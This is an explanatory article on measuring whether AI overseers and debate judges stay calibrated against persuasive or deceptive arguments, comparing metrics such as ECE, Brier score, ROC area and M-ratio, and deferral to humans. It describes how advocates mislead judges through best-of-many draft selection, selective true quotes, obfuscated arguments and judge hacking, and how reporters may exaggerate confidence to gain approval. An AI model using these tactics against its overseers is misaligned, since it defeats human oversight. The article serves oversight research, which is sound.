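# Overseer calibration under adversarial argument as a safety metric

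## What does it mean for an overseer to stay calibrated when the arguments may be deceptive?

In AI safety, an overseer is the person or model that decides whether another system's answer is right. An overseer is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If it is calibrated, about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is hardest to maintain when the overseer knows less than the system it oversees and has to rely on that system's arguments, some of which may be misleading.

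*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) studies a small version of this situation. A judge who has not read a science-fiction story must choose between two answers to a question about it, one of them right. Two advocates who have read the story argue for different answers, in turns of at most 750 characters. Up to 250 of those characters may be quotes from the story, which the software marks as verbatim. The judge can therefore trust that the quoted words appear in the story, but not that the advocate interprets them correctly. General knowledge is little help because the story is fiction. After each round the judge gives a probability for each answer, then either asks for more argument, for a small points penalty, or stops and makes the current probabilities final.

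When a judge settles on 90% confidence in an answer, the answer may be false, and the judge may also be overconfident, meaning that it is right less than 90% of the time when it reports that confidence. A single case can reveal only the first error, because even a calibrated judge is wrong in one out of ten verdicts at 90%.

The story stands in for a larger problem that researchers call scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) laid out a way to study this problem before such systems exist. Researchers pick a task that a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts come in only at the end, to grade it. The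 non-experts have to get the task right and also build justified confidence that they are getting it right. They need that confidence because outside the experiment there may be no expert to do the grading.

In the story experiment the judge is weak because it lacks information, but a judge can also be weak because it lacks skill. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added questions in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees everything the advocates see but is a less capable model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) likewise shows the judge a programming problem and a proposed solution in full, so its only difficulty is checking them. These two weaknesses probably affect confidence differently. A judge without the story knows there is a text it has not seen, while a judge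 that has read a whole proof and missed the flaw may have no sign that it missed anything.

### Debate and consultancy

When two advocates argue against each other before a judge, the protocol is a debate. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly, with two AI agents arguing and a human picking the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If one advocate quotes a line in which the captain promises to return, an opponent who has read the story can quote the next line, in which he burns the map. In the original proposal the agents choose their own answers and may even agree. Most experiments assign opposite answers instead, so one advocate always defends a falsehood. (Some researchers also use "debate" for groups of models that discuss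 a question and vote on it. That method has no separate judge and is a different thing.)

A consultancy is a debate with one of the two advocates removed. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline. A single consultant argues for one answer, which a coin flip determines to be the true one or the false one, and the judge may ask questions. With no opponent to quote what the consultant leaves out, the judge has to draw it out by questioning. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people's ratings of a model's outputs become its reward. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that sound true.

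Consultancy is also the protocol closest to everyday use. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. In everyday use, though, the model isn't randomly assigned an answer that may be false. Kenton and colleagues also study this variant, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it chooses.

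A judge's calibration depends on how the consultant's side is chosen, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another. When a coin flip picks the side, the fact that the consultant argues for an answer is no evidence for it, and the judge's confidence has to come entirely from the content of the argument. If the consultant instead picks its own side and is right nine times in ten, a judge who ignored the arguments and accepted every answer with 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated. In the coin-flip setting, the same judge would be right only half the time, and so overconfident by 40 percentage points.

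### Confidence, accuracy, calibration and discrimination

A judge's confidence is its stated probability that its verdict is correct. Accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are correct. Calibration is how closely the two match at each level of confidence, and a judge is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the judge's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones, regardless of whether the stated probabilities match its accuracy.

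Psychologists have long distinguished discrimination from over- or underconfidence. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) call the first "sensitivity" and the second "bias", and warn that people interpreting data often conflate them. Three invented judges, each answering 100 questions with two options, show how a judge can do well on one property and badly on another.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Right verdicts | What the judge has |
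|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50% on every question | 50 of 100 | Calibration, with chance accuracy and no discrimination |
| Ben | 99% on every question | 75 of 100 | Accuracy, with neither calibration nor discrimination |
| Cara | 99% on 50 questions, 90% on the other 50 | 35 of the first 50, 25 of the other 50 | Discrimination, with modest accuracy and no calibration |

An overseer can stay perfectly calibrated against any opponent by ignoring the arguments, but this kind of calibration is useless. Suppose Ann chooses between two answers by flipping a coin and reports 50% confidence in her choice. No advocate, however skilled, can make her overconfident. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a system assigns a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The system is perfectly calibrated,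 but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

Ben and Cara are both badly overconfident, but Cara's problem is easier to fix. Someone who knew her record could read her "99%" as 70% and her "90%" as 50%, which would make her calibrated without changing any of her verdicts. Reading Ben's "99%" as 75% would make him calibrated too, but he is equally sure of every verdict, so his confidence still couldn't be used to separate his 75 right verdicts from his 25 wrong ones.

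The properties are not wholly independent. Fleming and Lau note that a person who is purely guessing cannot tell which guesses are right, so discrimination requires some skill at the underlying task. The repair to Cara's numbers works only if her record still reflects how she performs, which it will as long as the next hundred cases resemble the last hundred.

### What makes an argument adversarial

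An adversarial argument is one chosen to win the judge's agreement whether or not the claim is true. An advocate without malice, even one who holds the right answer, may also pick whatever persuades best, so a judge cannot simply distrust everything persuasive. The trouble comes from choosing arguments for how well they persuade. Bowman and colleagues observe that a debater on the wrong side is under pressure to find the most compelling evidence for the wrong answer, even when the debater is a model that is usually helpful.

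In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) explicitly selected arguments for persuasiveness, without regard to truth. In their version of the story experiment, an advocate model writes up to 16 candidate arguments, and a second model, which has not read the story, picks the one it expects to be most persuasive. They define persuasiveness by how often the judge sides with the advocate.

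A consultant can make a calibrated judge overconfident by submitting the most convincing of several drafts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the consultant is assigned the true answer half the time, and a single draft convinces the judge in 50% of cases when the answer is true and 5% when it is false. Convincing drafts then support the true answer ten times out of eleven, so a judge who reports 91% confidence whenever it is convinced is calibrated. Now suppose the consultant writes 16 drafts and submits the most convincing one. If the drafts succeed or fail independently, at least one convinces the judge in nearly every case where the answer is true and in about 56% of cases (1 − 0.95¹⁶) where it is false. The judge feels as convinced as before and still reports 91% confidence, but these verdicts are now right only about 64% of the time.

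The judge reads arguments as well as it did before, but the arguments that make it confident are no longer an ordinary sample of convincing ones, because somebody has selected them for being convincing. A judge who knew about the 16 drafts could report 64% confidence and be calibrated again, but the winning draft doesn't show how many others the consultant discarded.

Accuracy barely changes. If the judge rejects every answer it is not convinced of, it gets 72.5% of all cases right with one draft and 72% with 16, because the extra drafts also help the consultant argue for true answers. The judge's rejections become more reliable and its acceptances much less reliable, but overall accuracy combines the two. Other starting numbers would give a less striking result, but the example shows that accuracy can hold steady while the same level of confidence no longer implies the same chance of being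 right.

Irving and colleagues built the same effect into a game with images. The judge is a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. Two players see the whole image, claim different digits, and take turns revealing pixels to the judge. They cannot lie about a pixel, but a dishonest player can choose the ones most likely to fool the judge. The revealed pixels are then all genuine, but together they are unlike the random selections the classifier was trained on.

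What a judge can do about a misleading argument depends on how it misleads. An outright lie is a false statement of fact, such as a claim that the story contains a scene it does not. A judge can catch lies by checking, which is what the verbatim marks on quotations are for, and an informed opponent can catch them too.

Even if a judge verifies every quotation, selective true evidence can still mislead them. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer can quote three passages that fit it and leave out a fourth that doesn't. Each verified quotation gives the judge another reason to feel sure, so careful checking may raise confidence in a false answer. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano), a report on trials of debate among people, describes the problem as a set of claims that are each correct but together imply something false. Emphasis and style can mislead in a similar way. In *AI Safety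 via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about detective stories in which neither side may invent facts. One side then gets a rhetorical advantage by exploiting the judge's attachment to whatever came first, adding professional-sounding jargon, padding its case, or using a logical fallacy.

Confusing arguments leave the judge unable to find the mistake even when it suspects one. Some are ambiguous or evasive. Others are what Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments, long chains of reasoning with a fatal flaw that neither debater can locate. Their simplest example is about a very large number whose prime factors are extremely hard to find. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above X, and therefore none at all. The honest debater knows that one of the two steps must be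 false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge, since the two sides' arguments look so different, but they think the ones they constructed for physics problems are much harder to tell from honest reasoning.

A long argument with only a few flawed steps makes it hard for a judge to know how confident to be, because almost any step the judge inspects is sound. A judge who is 99% sure of each step may well feel 99% sure of the conclusion. But if the argument needs a hundred such steps and their errors are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 37%.

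*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge hacking" for cases where AI systems learn to exploit a judge's biases and prior beliefs. Michael and colleagues hope that when the advocates' arguments become too complex to follow, the judge will fail to find the truth but say that it is unsure, so the oversight will "fail gracefully". That depends on calibration, because a wrong verdict given with 55% confidence can be sent to a human or a more careful reviewer, while one given with 95% confidence will probably be accepted without further review.

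This leaves two questions about any overseer that relies on arguments from other people or systems. The empirical question is whether its confidence still matches how often it is right when the arguments were chosen to persuade it. The measurement question is whether a safety measure should track that match, instead of accuracy or alongside it, given that Ann would get a perfect score on such a test.

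## How can an overseer's calibration be measured?

Measuring calibration requires many verdicts on questions whose answers the experimenter knows. Suppose a judge answers 100 two-choice questions alone, then 100 similar ones after reading arguments an advocate picked for their persuasiveness. The judge always reports either 60% or 90% confidence.

| | Verdicts at 60% | Right | Verdicts at 90% | Right |
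|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before argument | 50 | 30 (60%) | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| After argument | 20 | 12 (60%) | 80 | 52 (65%) |

The judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 64%. It also gives 30 more verdicts at 90% confidence than before, and only 65% of its verdicts at that confidence are now correct.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram sorts verdicts into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated judge's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident judge's points fall below it. Before argument, both of the example judge's points are on the diagonal. Afterwards, the point at 60% confidence stays there and the point at 90% confidence drops to 65% accuracy. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, advises placing each point at the bin's mean confidence,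 because the bin's midpoint is misleading when most of the verdicts are near one end. The diagram's main weakness is that it doesn't show how many verdicts each point represents, unless someone adds counts or error bars. The example judge's diagram would look the same whether the point at 90% confidence represented 20 verdicts or 80.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the vertical gaps, weighted by bin size:

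ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of verdicts in bin k and N is the total. The example judge's ECE is 0 before argument and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 after it. The formula takes absolute values, so underconfidence adds to ECE just as overconfidence does. A safety test should therefore also report the direction of each gap.

Ann, the judge from the earlier example who flips a coin and always reports 50%, has an ECE of zero. ECE can even rank a less useful judge above a more useful one. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time, and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The first model's ECE is zero and the second's is 0.16, but only the second model's confidence shows which answers need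 checking.

### The Brier score, the log score and honest reports

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is the confidence in verdict i, and yᵢ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right verdict at 90% confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one scores 0.81. The example judge's score rises from 0.165 before argument to 0.28 after it. Ann would score 0.25, so by this measure the judge has become worse than someone who ignores the questions, although it still gets 64% of them right.

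According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A little algebra shows why his works. Suppose a judge believes its verdict has probability q of being right, and reports p. Its expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when p equals q, so the judge does best by reporting what it believes. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The distance between confidence and outcome, |c − y|, is not a proper rule. Under it, a judge that is 70% confident expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

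The log score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

In the example, the log score rises from 0.50 to 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the coin-flipper. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats extreme confidence. The penalty for a wrong verdict is 2.3 at 90% confidence, 4.6 at 99% and infinite at 100%. That is attractive for a safety measure, but Lane warns that a single case can then dominate the average. Even one error in the answer key may give the judge an enormous penalty for a correct verdict.

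The two rules can also disagree about which judge is better. Ben, the judge from the earlier example who reports 99% on everything and is right 75% of the time, has a Brier score of 0.245, slightly better than the coin-flipper's 0.25. His log score is 1.16, much worse than the coin-flipper's 0.69. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so anyone testing an overseer has to choose the rule with its use in mind.

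Proper scoring rules reward a judge for reporting its beliefs honestly, but those beliefs may still be miscalibrated. If an advocate convinces the judge that its verdict is 90% likely to be right, the judge will expect to score best by reporting 90%, even if such verdicts are right only 65% of the time.

The incentive for honesty can also fail if the judge gains something else from its report. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses reporters whose approval and Brier score both depend on the same report. In its running example, approval is worth 0.09 on the scale of the Brier penalty. Overstating a belief by 0.3 adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the expected penalty, so any smaller exaggeration that secures approval benefits the reporter. If approval requires a report of 70%, a reporter who believes 50% will say 70%. An overseer would have the same incentive to exaggerate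 if its training rewarded it for keeping cases that it could have passed to a human.

### Splitting the Brier score

A Brier score can be poor because the judge's confidence doesn't match its accuracy, because the judge can't tell its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, or because it makes many mistakes. A standard decomposition separates these effects. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits it to Murphy (1973) and its extension to every proper score, including the log score, to Bröcker (2009).

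The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts from the same algebra as the honesty argument. In a bin where the judge reports p and is right with frequency q, the average penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaging over the bins and rearranging the second term gives

Brier = Σₖ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Here wₖ is the share of verdicts in bin k and ȳ is overall accuracy. The first term, which statisticians often call "reliability", measures calibration, and lower is better. The second term, resolution, measures how widely the bins' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. The last term, uncertainty, is the score a judge would get by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

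| | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before argument | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | 0.165 |
| After argument | 0.0500 | 0.0004 | 0.2304 | 0.280 |

Less than half of the increase in the Brier score comes from the calibration term. The rest comes from the judge making more mistakes and losing nearly all of its resolution. Before argument, a verdict given at 90% confidence was much more likely to be right than one given at 60%. Afterwards, verdicts at those levels were right 65% and 60% of the time, so even someone who corrected the judge's confidence to match its new record would learn little from it.

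Lane describes the uncertainty term as a property of the data, unrelated to the classifier. That is true for a weather forecaster, who has no effect on how often it rains. But when a judge rates its own verdicts, the outcome is the judge's own performance, as Fleming and Lau note. Misleading arguments cause more errors, which increases the uncertainty term unless the judge was already wrong at least half the time.

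For the same reason, Brier scores from tasks of different difficulty are hard to compare. *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out that always predicting the base rate q gives a score of q(1 − q). A score of 0.165 beats that baseline for a judge who is right 75% of the time, but is much worse than the baseline for a judge who is right 95% of the time, since always reporting 95% would score under 0.05. The split also needs several verdicts at each confidence level. If a judge gives a different number every time, the experimenter has to group the verdicts into bins first.

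### Separating right verdicts from wrong ones

The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for confidence measures discrimination. To draw the curve, the experimenter calculates the share of right verdicts and the share of wrong verdicts that reach each confidence threshold, then plots the first share against the second. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, and an area of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

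Before the argument, the judge reports 90% confidence in 60% of its right verdicts and 20% of its wrong ones, which gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.70. Afterwards, it reports 90% confidence in 81% of its right verdicts and 78% of its wrong ones, and the area falls to 0.52.

The area depends only on the order of the confidence levels. If the judge replaced every "60%" with "98%" and every "90%" with "99%", the area would not change, so it cannot detect overconfidence. The area also tends to be higher on easier tasks. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, asked three language models to make simple two-way classifications and rate their confidence. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the area was strongly correlated with how well the model did the task (a rank correlation of 0.9).

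Selective accuracy is closer to how people would use an overseer. The judge keeps the verdicts at or above a threshold and defers the others:

Coverage = verdicts kept / all verdicts

Selective accuracy = right verdicts kept / verdicts kept

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual trade-off, in which rejecting more cases lowers the error rate among those that remain. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the example judge keeps half the cases before argument, and deferring the rest raises its accuracy from 75% to 90%. After argument it keeps 80% of cases, and deferring its 20 least confident verdicts raises accuracy only from 64% to 65%.

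Plotting selective accuracy at every coverage level shows the full trade-off between the two, but the curve, like the ROC area, depends only on the ranking of the verdicts. It can also mislead when many verdicts share the same confidence, as happens when a judge reports round numbers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that some earlier software ranked tied cases one by one, in effect at random, which added noise to the curve. The example judge has only two operating points in each round, and reaching any point between them would require choosing among verdicts with the same confidence.

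Selective accuracy leaves out how many errors get through in total, because its denominator shrinks as the judge defers more. Dividing by all the verdicts fixes that:

Share wrong at high confidence = wrong verdicts at or above the threshold / all verdicts

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this generalized risk, the risk of a silent failure, assessed before anyone decides which cases to reject. In the example, it rises from 5% to 28%, so mistakes that would pass without review increase more than fivefold while accuracy falls by 11 percentage points. A judge can score zero by never reporting high confidence, so the figure means little without coverage. It also depends on the threshold. At 95%, the example judge would score zero in both rounds.

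### Two proposals for judges under argument

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, designed a measure specifically for misled judges. In their set-up one language model explains the correct answer neutrally, another defends a false answer as forcefully as it can, and a third chooses between them. The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. Their Confidence-Weighted Persuasion Override Rate (CW-POR) gives each verdict a weight equal to the judge's confidence:

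CW-POR = (sum of confidence over wrong verdicts) / (sum of confidence over all verdicts)

If every wrong verdict in the example counts as an override, the confidence-weighted override rate is 16.5/75 = 0.22 before argument and 30/84 = 0.36 after it. The unweighted rates are 0.25 and 0.36. Weighting lowers the rate before argument because the judge was less confident when it was wrong. After argument, the judge was almost equally confident in its right and wrong verdicts, so weighting makes almost no difference.

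The weighted rate reflects errors and discrimination, but not calibration. It equals the error rate multiplied by the ratio of the judge's mean confidence when wrong to its mean confidence overall, so scaling every confidence by the same factor leaves it unchanged. A judge who always reports 51% confidence gets the same result as one who always reports 99%, if they make the same number of mistakes. The formula also doesn't subtract the mistakes the judge would have made without a persuader, so the term "override" can overstate the persuader's effect.

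Another difficulty is that Agarwal and Khanna's confidence score can't be checked for calibration in the ordinary way, because it isn't an estimate of how often the verdict is right. They multiply the judge's own confidence rating, rescaled from a five-point scale, by the relative probability the model assigns to its chosen answer over the alternative. In their illustration, 0.8 times 0.92 gives 0.736.

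The other proposal comes from psychology. Zaman's forum post *Can We Trust the Judge?* suggests asking debate judges to rate the truth of each subclaim and their confidence in that rating, and then computing a quantity called the M-ratio. It is a proposal without data. The method uses signal detection theory, which models each case as giving the judge some amount of internal evidence. For true and false claims the evidence follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width, and the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"):

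d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge calls true, the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that it calls true, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Meta-d′ is calculated from the judge's confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its ratings to separate correct judgments from incorrect ones as well as the judge's do. The M-ratio is meta-d′ / d′. Fleming and Lau explain that a value of 0.7 means 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the judge rates its confidence. In Servajean and Servajean's tests, the M-ratios of GPT-5 and two other models ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

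The M-ratio corrects for the effect of task difficulty on the ROC area, which can reverse a comparison between models. Servajean and Servajean found that Mistral-Medium-2508 on one task had a smaller ROC area than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on another but a larger M-ratio, meaning that Mistral had weaker evidence but used it better when rating its confidence.

To apply the M-ratio to the example, we must also assume that each answer is right half the time and that the judge's errors fall equally on both. Then d′ is 1.35 before argument and 0.72 after it. Fitting the confidence ratings gives a meta-d′ of about 1.72 before and 0.25 after, so the M-ratio falls from 1.28 to 0.35. The argument leaves the judge with less evidence, and the judge also uses what remains much less well when rating its confidence. An M-ratio above 1 implies that the judge used more evidence for its rating than it had for its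 verdict, which can happen when more information arrives between the two. Here, the value is above 1 because the invented numbers don't fit the bell curves.

The M-ratio measures how well a judge's confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones, relative to its ability at the task. Zaman describes a ratio of 1 as "optimal calibration" and one below 0.5 as poor calibration, but a judge could score 1 and still be badly overconfident. Rating subclaims also cannot catch an advocate who misleads using only true statements.

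Fleming and Lau warn that the M-ratio can take extreme values when d′ is small, which is likely when an advocate has pushed the judge close to chance. The standard version also needs a choice between two alternatives. Cacioli withdrew M-ratio results for open-ended questions because, without such a choice, the calculation pushes the ratio towards 1 whatever the model does. The replacement measure is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that knowing the confidence removes. In the example, it drops from 11% to about 0.1%.

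Ann makes a useful comparison for all of these measures.

| Measure | Before argument | After argument | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 64% | 50% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Log score | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Coverage at a 90% threshold | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Selective accuracy at that threshold | 90% | 65% | none kept |
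| Share of all verdicts wrong at 90% | 5% | 28% | 0% |
| CW-POR | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| M-ratio | 1.28 | 0.35 | undefined |

Ann gets the best possible result on ECE and on confident errors, so an evaluation should report accuracy, coverage or the area under the ROC curve alongside those two figures.

### Bins, small samples and the top of the scale

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on where the experimenter draws the bins. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time at 60% confidence and 80% of the time at 90% confidence, with equal numbers of verdicts at each level. Putting each confidence level in its own bin gives an ECE of 0.10. Putting both in one bin gives zero, because the underconfidence and overconfidence cancel. Narrow bins avoid this but hold fewer verdicts, so each bin's accuracy varies more by chance. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that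 the best number of bins depends on sample size.

Chance gaps between a judge's confidence and its accuracy don't cancel out in ECE, because a gap in either direction counts as error. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the usual estimate is too high on average, and that this can happen even when the true error is zero. A perfectly calibrated judge with 50 verdicts at 60% confidence and 50 at 90% would have a measured ECE of about 0.04 on average. If its 100 verdicts were spread evenly over ten bins between 50% and 100%, the average would be roughly 0.1, half the size of the effect in the worked example. The same paper gives a way to estimate this bias and subtract it.

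The M-ratio and related measures need large samples too. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 such measures by corrupting a few confidence ratings. Corrupting 2% of the ratings lowered the measures by an average of 0.35 standard deviations of their normal fluctuation when they were calculated from 50 trials, and by 1.04 with 400 trials. A small debate experiment could therefore easily miss a modest loss of discrimination.

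An average over all bins can also hide a large error in the bin that matters most. Suppose a judge gives 900 verdicts at 60% confidence and is right on 60% of them, then gives 100 at 99% confidence and is right on only 70%. The ECE is 0.029, which looks excellent. Yet 30 of the 99% verdicts are wrong, when the judge's stated confidence implied one, and these are the verdicts most likely to escape review.

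*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar criticism of ECE and proposes a TH-Score that uses only the verdicts at the two ends of the confidence scale. The score multiplies the share of verdicts there by (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1), where accuracy covers only those verdicts. However, a judge can improve its score by becoming more overconfident. A judge that puts half its verdicts in the top range and gets 70% of those right scores 0.11. If it moves the rest into the top range too, and is right on 65% overall, it scores 0.16. Reporting the top range's share of verdicts and its accuracy separately avoids this problem.

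### Why deceptive cases cannot be tested alone

Even a perfectly calibrated judge would look badly overconfident if calibration were tested only on the cases where the advocate argued for a false answer, which are the cases that raise the worry about deception. The calibrated judge described earlier sees a single draft from the consultant and accepts convincing drafts with 91% confidence. If the experimenter keeps only the false answers, every acceptance in the sample is wrong, so the judge appears to be 91% confident and 0% accurate. Keeping only the true answers would make the same judge look underconfident, because every acceptance would be right.

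If a calibration test includes only false answers, the correct verdict is fixed in advance by information the judge didn't have. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the same mistake in economics and weather forecasting, where people tend to examine forecasts only after a disaster. The paper simulates an ideal forecaster and an "extremist" whose forecasts are always far too high. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error was about ten times the ideal forecaster's (6.96 against 0.67), but on the highest 5% of outcomes it was lower (1.61 against 2.12). A test on false answers alone would likewise favour a judge who rejected everything with total confidence, even though that judge would be wrong about every true answer.

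*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what the forecaster predicted and then looking at the outcomes. For an overseer, this means grouping verdicts by stated confidence while keeping true and false answers together in the proportions the test is meant to represent. Comparing one draft with the best of 16 is still fair, because the number of drafts doesn't determine whether the answer is true. Studying only debates in which one side defends a falsehood is also fair, as long as the judge has to work out which side.

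Results on false answers alone are still worth reporting as error rates. In the consultancy example, the share of false answers that the judge accepted rose from 5% to about 56%.

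## Why might calibration matter more than accuracy when doubtful cases can go to a human?

When every verdict takes effect, the judge with fewer errors is better. But when judges can pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, a less accurate judge may do less harm overall if its doubts fall on the cases it gets wrong and the reviewer does better on them.

### The deferral rule

Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should reject a case instead of labelling it. Suppose an error costs L, a review costs r, and the reviewer is always right. Acting on a verdict that has probability p of being right costs (1 − p) × L on average, while a review costs r. It is therefore cheaper to defer when

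(1 − p) × L > r, which is the same as p < 1 − r/L

The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) calls this Chow's rule. If an error costs 100 and a review costs 10, the judge should defer to a human whenever its confidence is below 90%. The table applies that threshold to four invented judges, each deciding 1,000 cases.

| Judge | Right verdicts | Stated confidence | Cases deferred | Errors that take effect | Total cost |
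|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 99% on all | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| B | 800 | 99% on 600, 51.5% on 400 | 400 | 6 | 4,600 |
| C | 800 | 80% on all | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| D | 800 | 99% on 600, 95% on 400 | 0 | 200 | 20,000 |

Judge B makes twice as many mistakes as Judge A but costs less than half as much when a human reviews its doubtful verdicts. B is calibrated, so 594 of its 600 confident verdicts are right, and the six errors cost 600. The other 400 verdicts are little better than coin flips, and reviewing them costs 4,000. B is cheaper than A if each review costs less than 23.5. Without human review, B would cost 20,000 and A would be the better choice.

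Judge C is also calibrated, but it has the same confidence in every verdict, so it defers every case to a human. Its total is 10,000, the same as A's.

Correcting A's overconfidence would not reduce its cost. If A reported its true accuracy of 90%, its confidence would be exactly at the threshold, and keeping all its cases would cost 10,000, the same as deferring them all. B costs less because of its discrimination, which A lacks entirely. Judge D has the same discrimination as B, since it gives the same 600 cases the higher confidence. But D reports 95% on the doubtful cases, so it keeps them all and costs more than four times as much as B.

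Calibration limits the total cost. At a 90% threshold, a calibrated judge's kept verdicts are wrong at most 10% of the time, so they cost at most 10 each on average. Each deferred case also costs 10, so 1,000 cases cost no more than about 10,000, however inaccurate the judge is. Discrimination determines how far the total falls below that limit. An overconfident judge can exceed it, as D shows.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that 1 − r/L is the best threshold for a calibrated agent, and that the expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in the agent's confidence. In practice only some biases matter, because the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. B could report any confidence under 90% on its 400 doubtful cases without changing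 the result.

A model that knows how likely it is to be right may still decide badly when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight language models tasks such as predicting whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate such predictions tend to be, and asked whether to act or escalate to a human. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B mostly acted unless the accuracy was below about 54%, while four other models mostly escalated even at 90%. The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold. It followed that threshold in 76% of cases, up from 65%, and in 87% when it also reasoned for longer. That is a reason to have the judge report a probability and let the people responsible for the system set the threshold.

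### Is a good ranking enough?

Judge D's problem is easy to fix without changing its calibration. Anyone with enough labelled cases would notice that the verdicts D gives with 95% confidence are right only about half the time, and could set the cut-off at 97%. D would then defer the same 400 cases as B and cost the same 4,600.

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* turns this into a general objection. If confidence is only used to select cases, it needs to rank them well. The cut-off can come from a validation set, for instance one that filters out 20% of cases or leaves at most 5% errors, so nobody has to interpret the confidence as a probability. On this view, a safety metric for overseers that can defer should measure discrimination rather than calibration.

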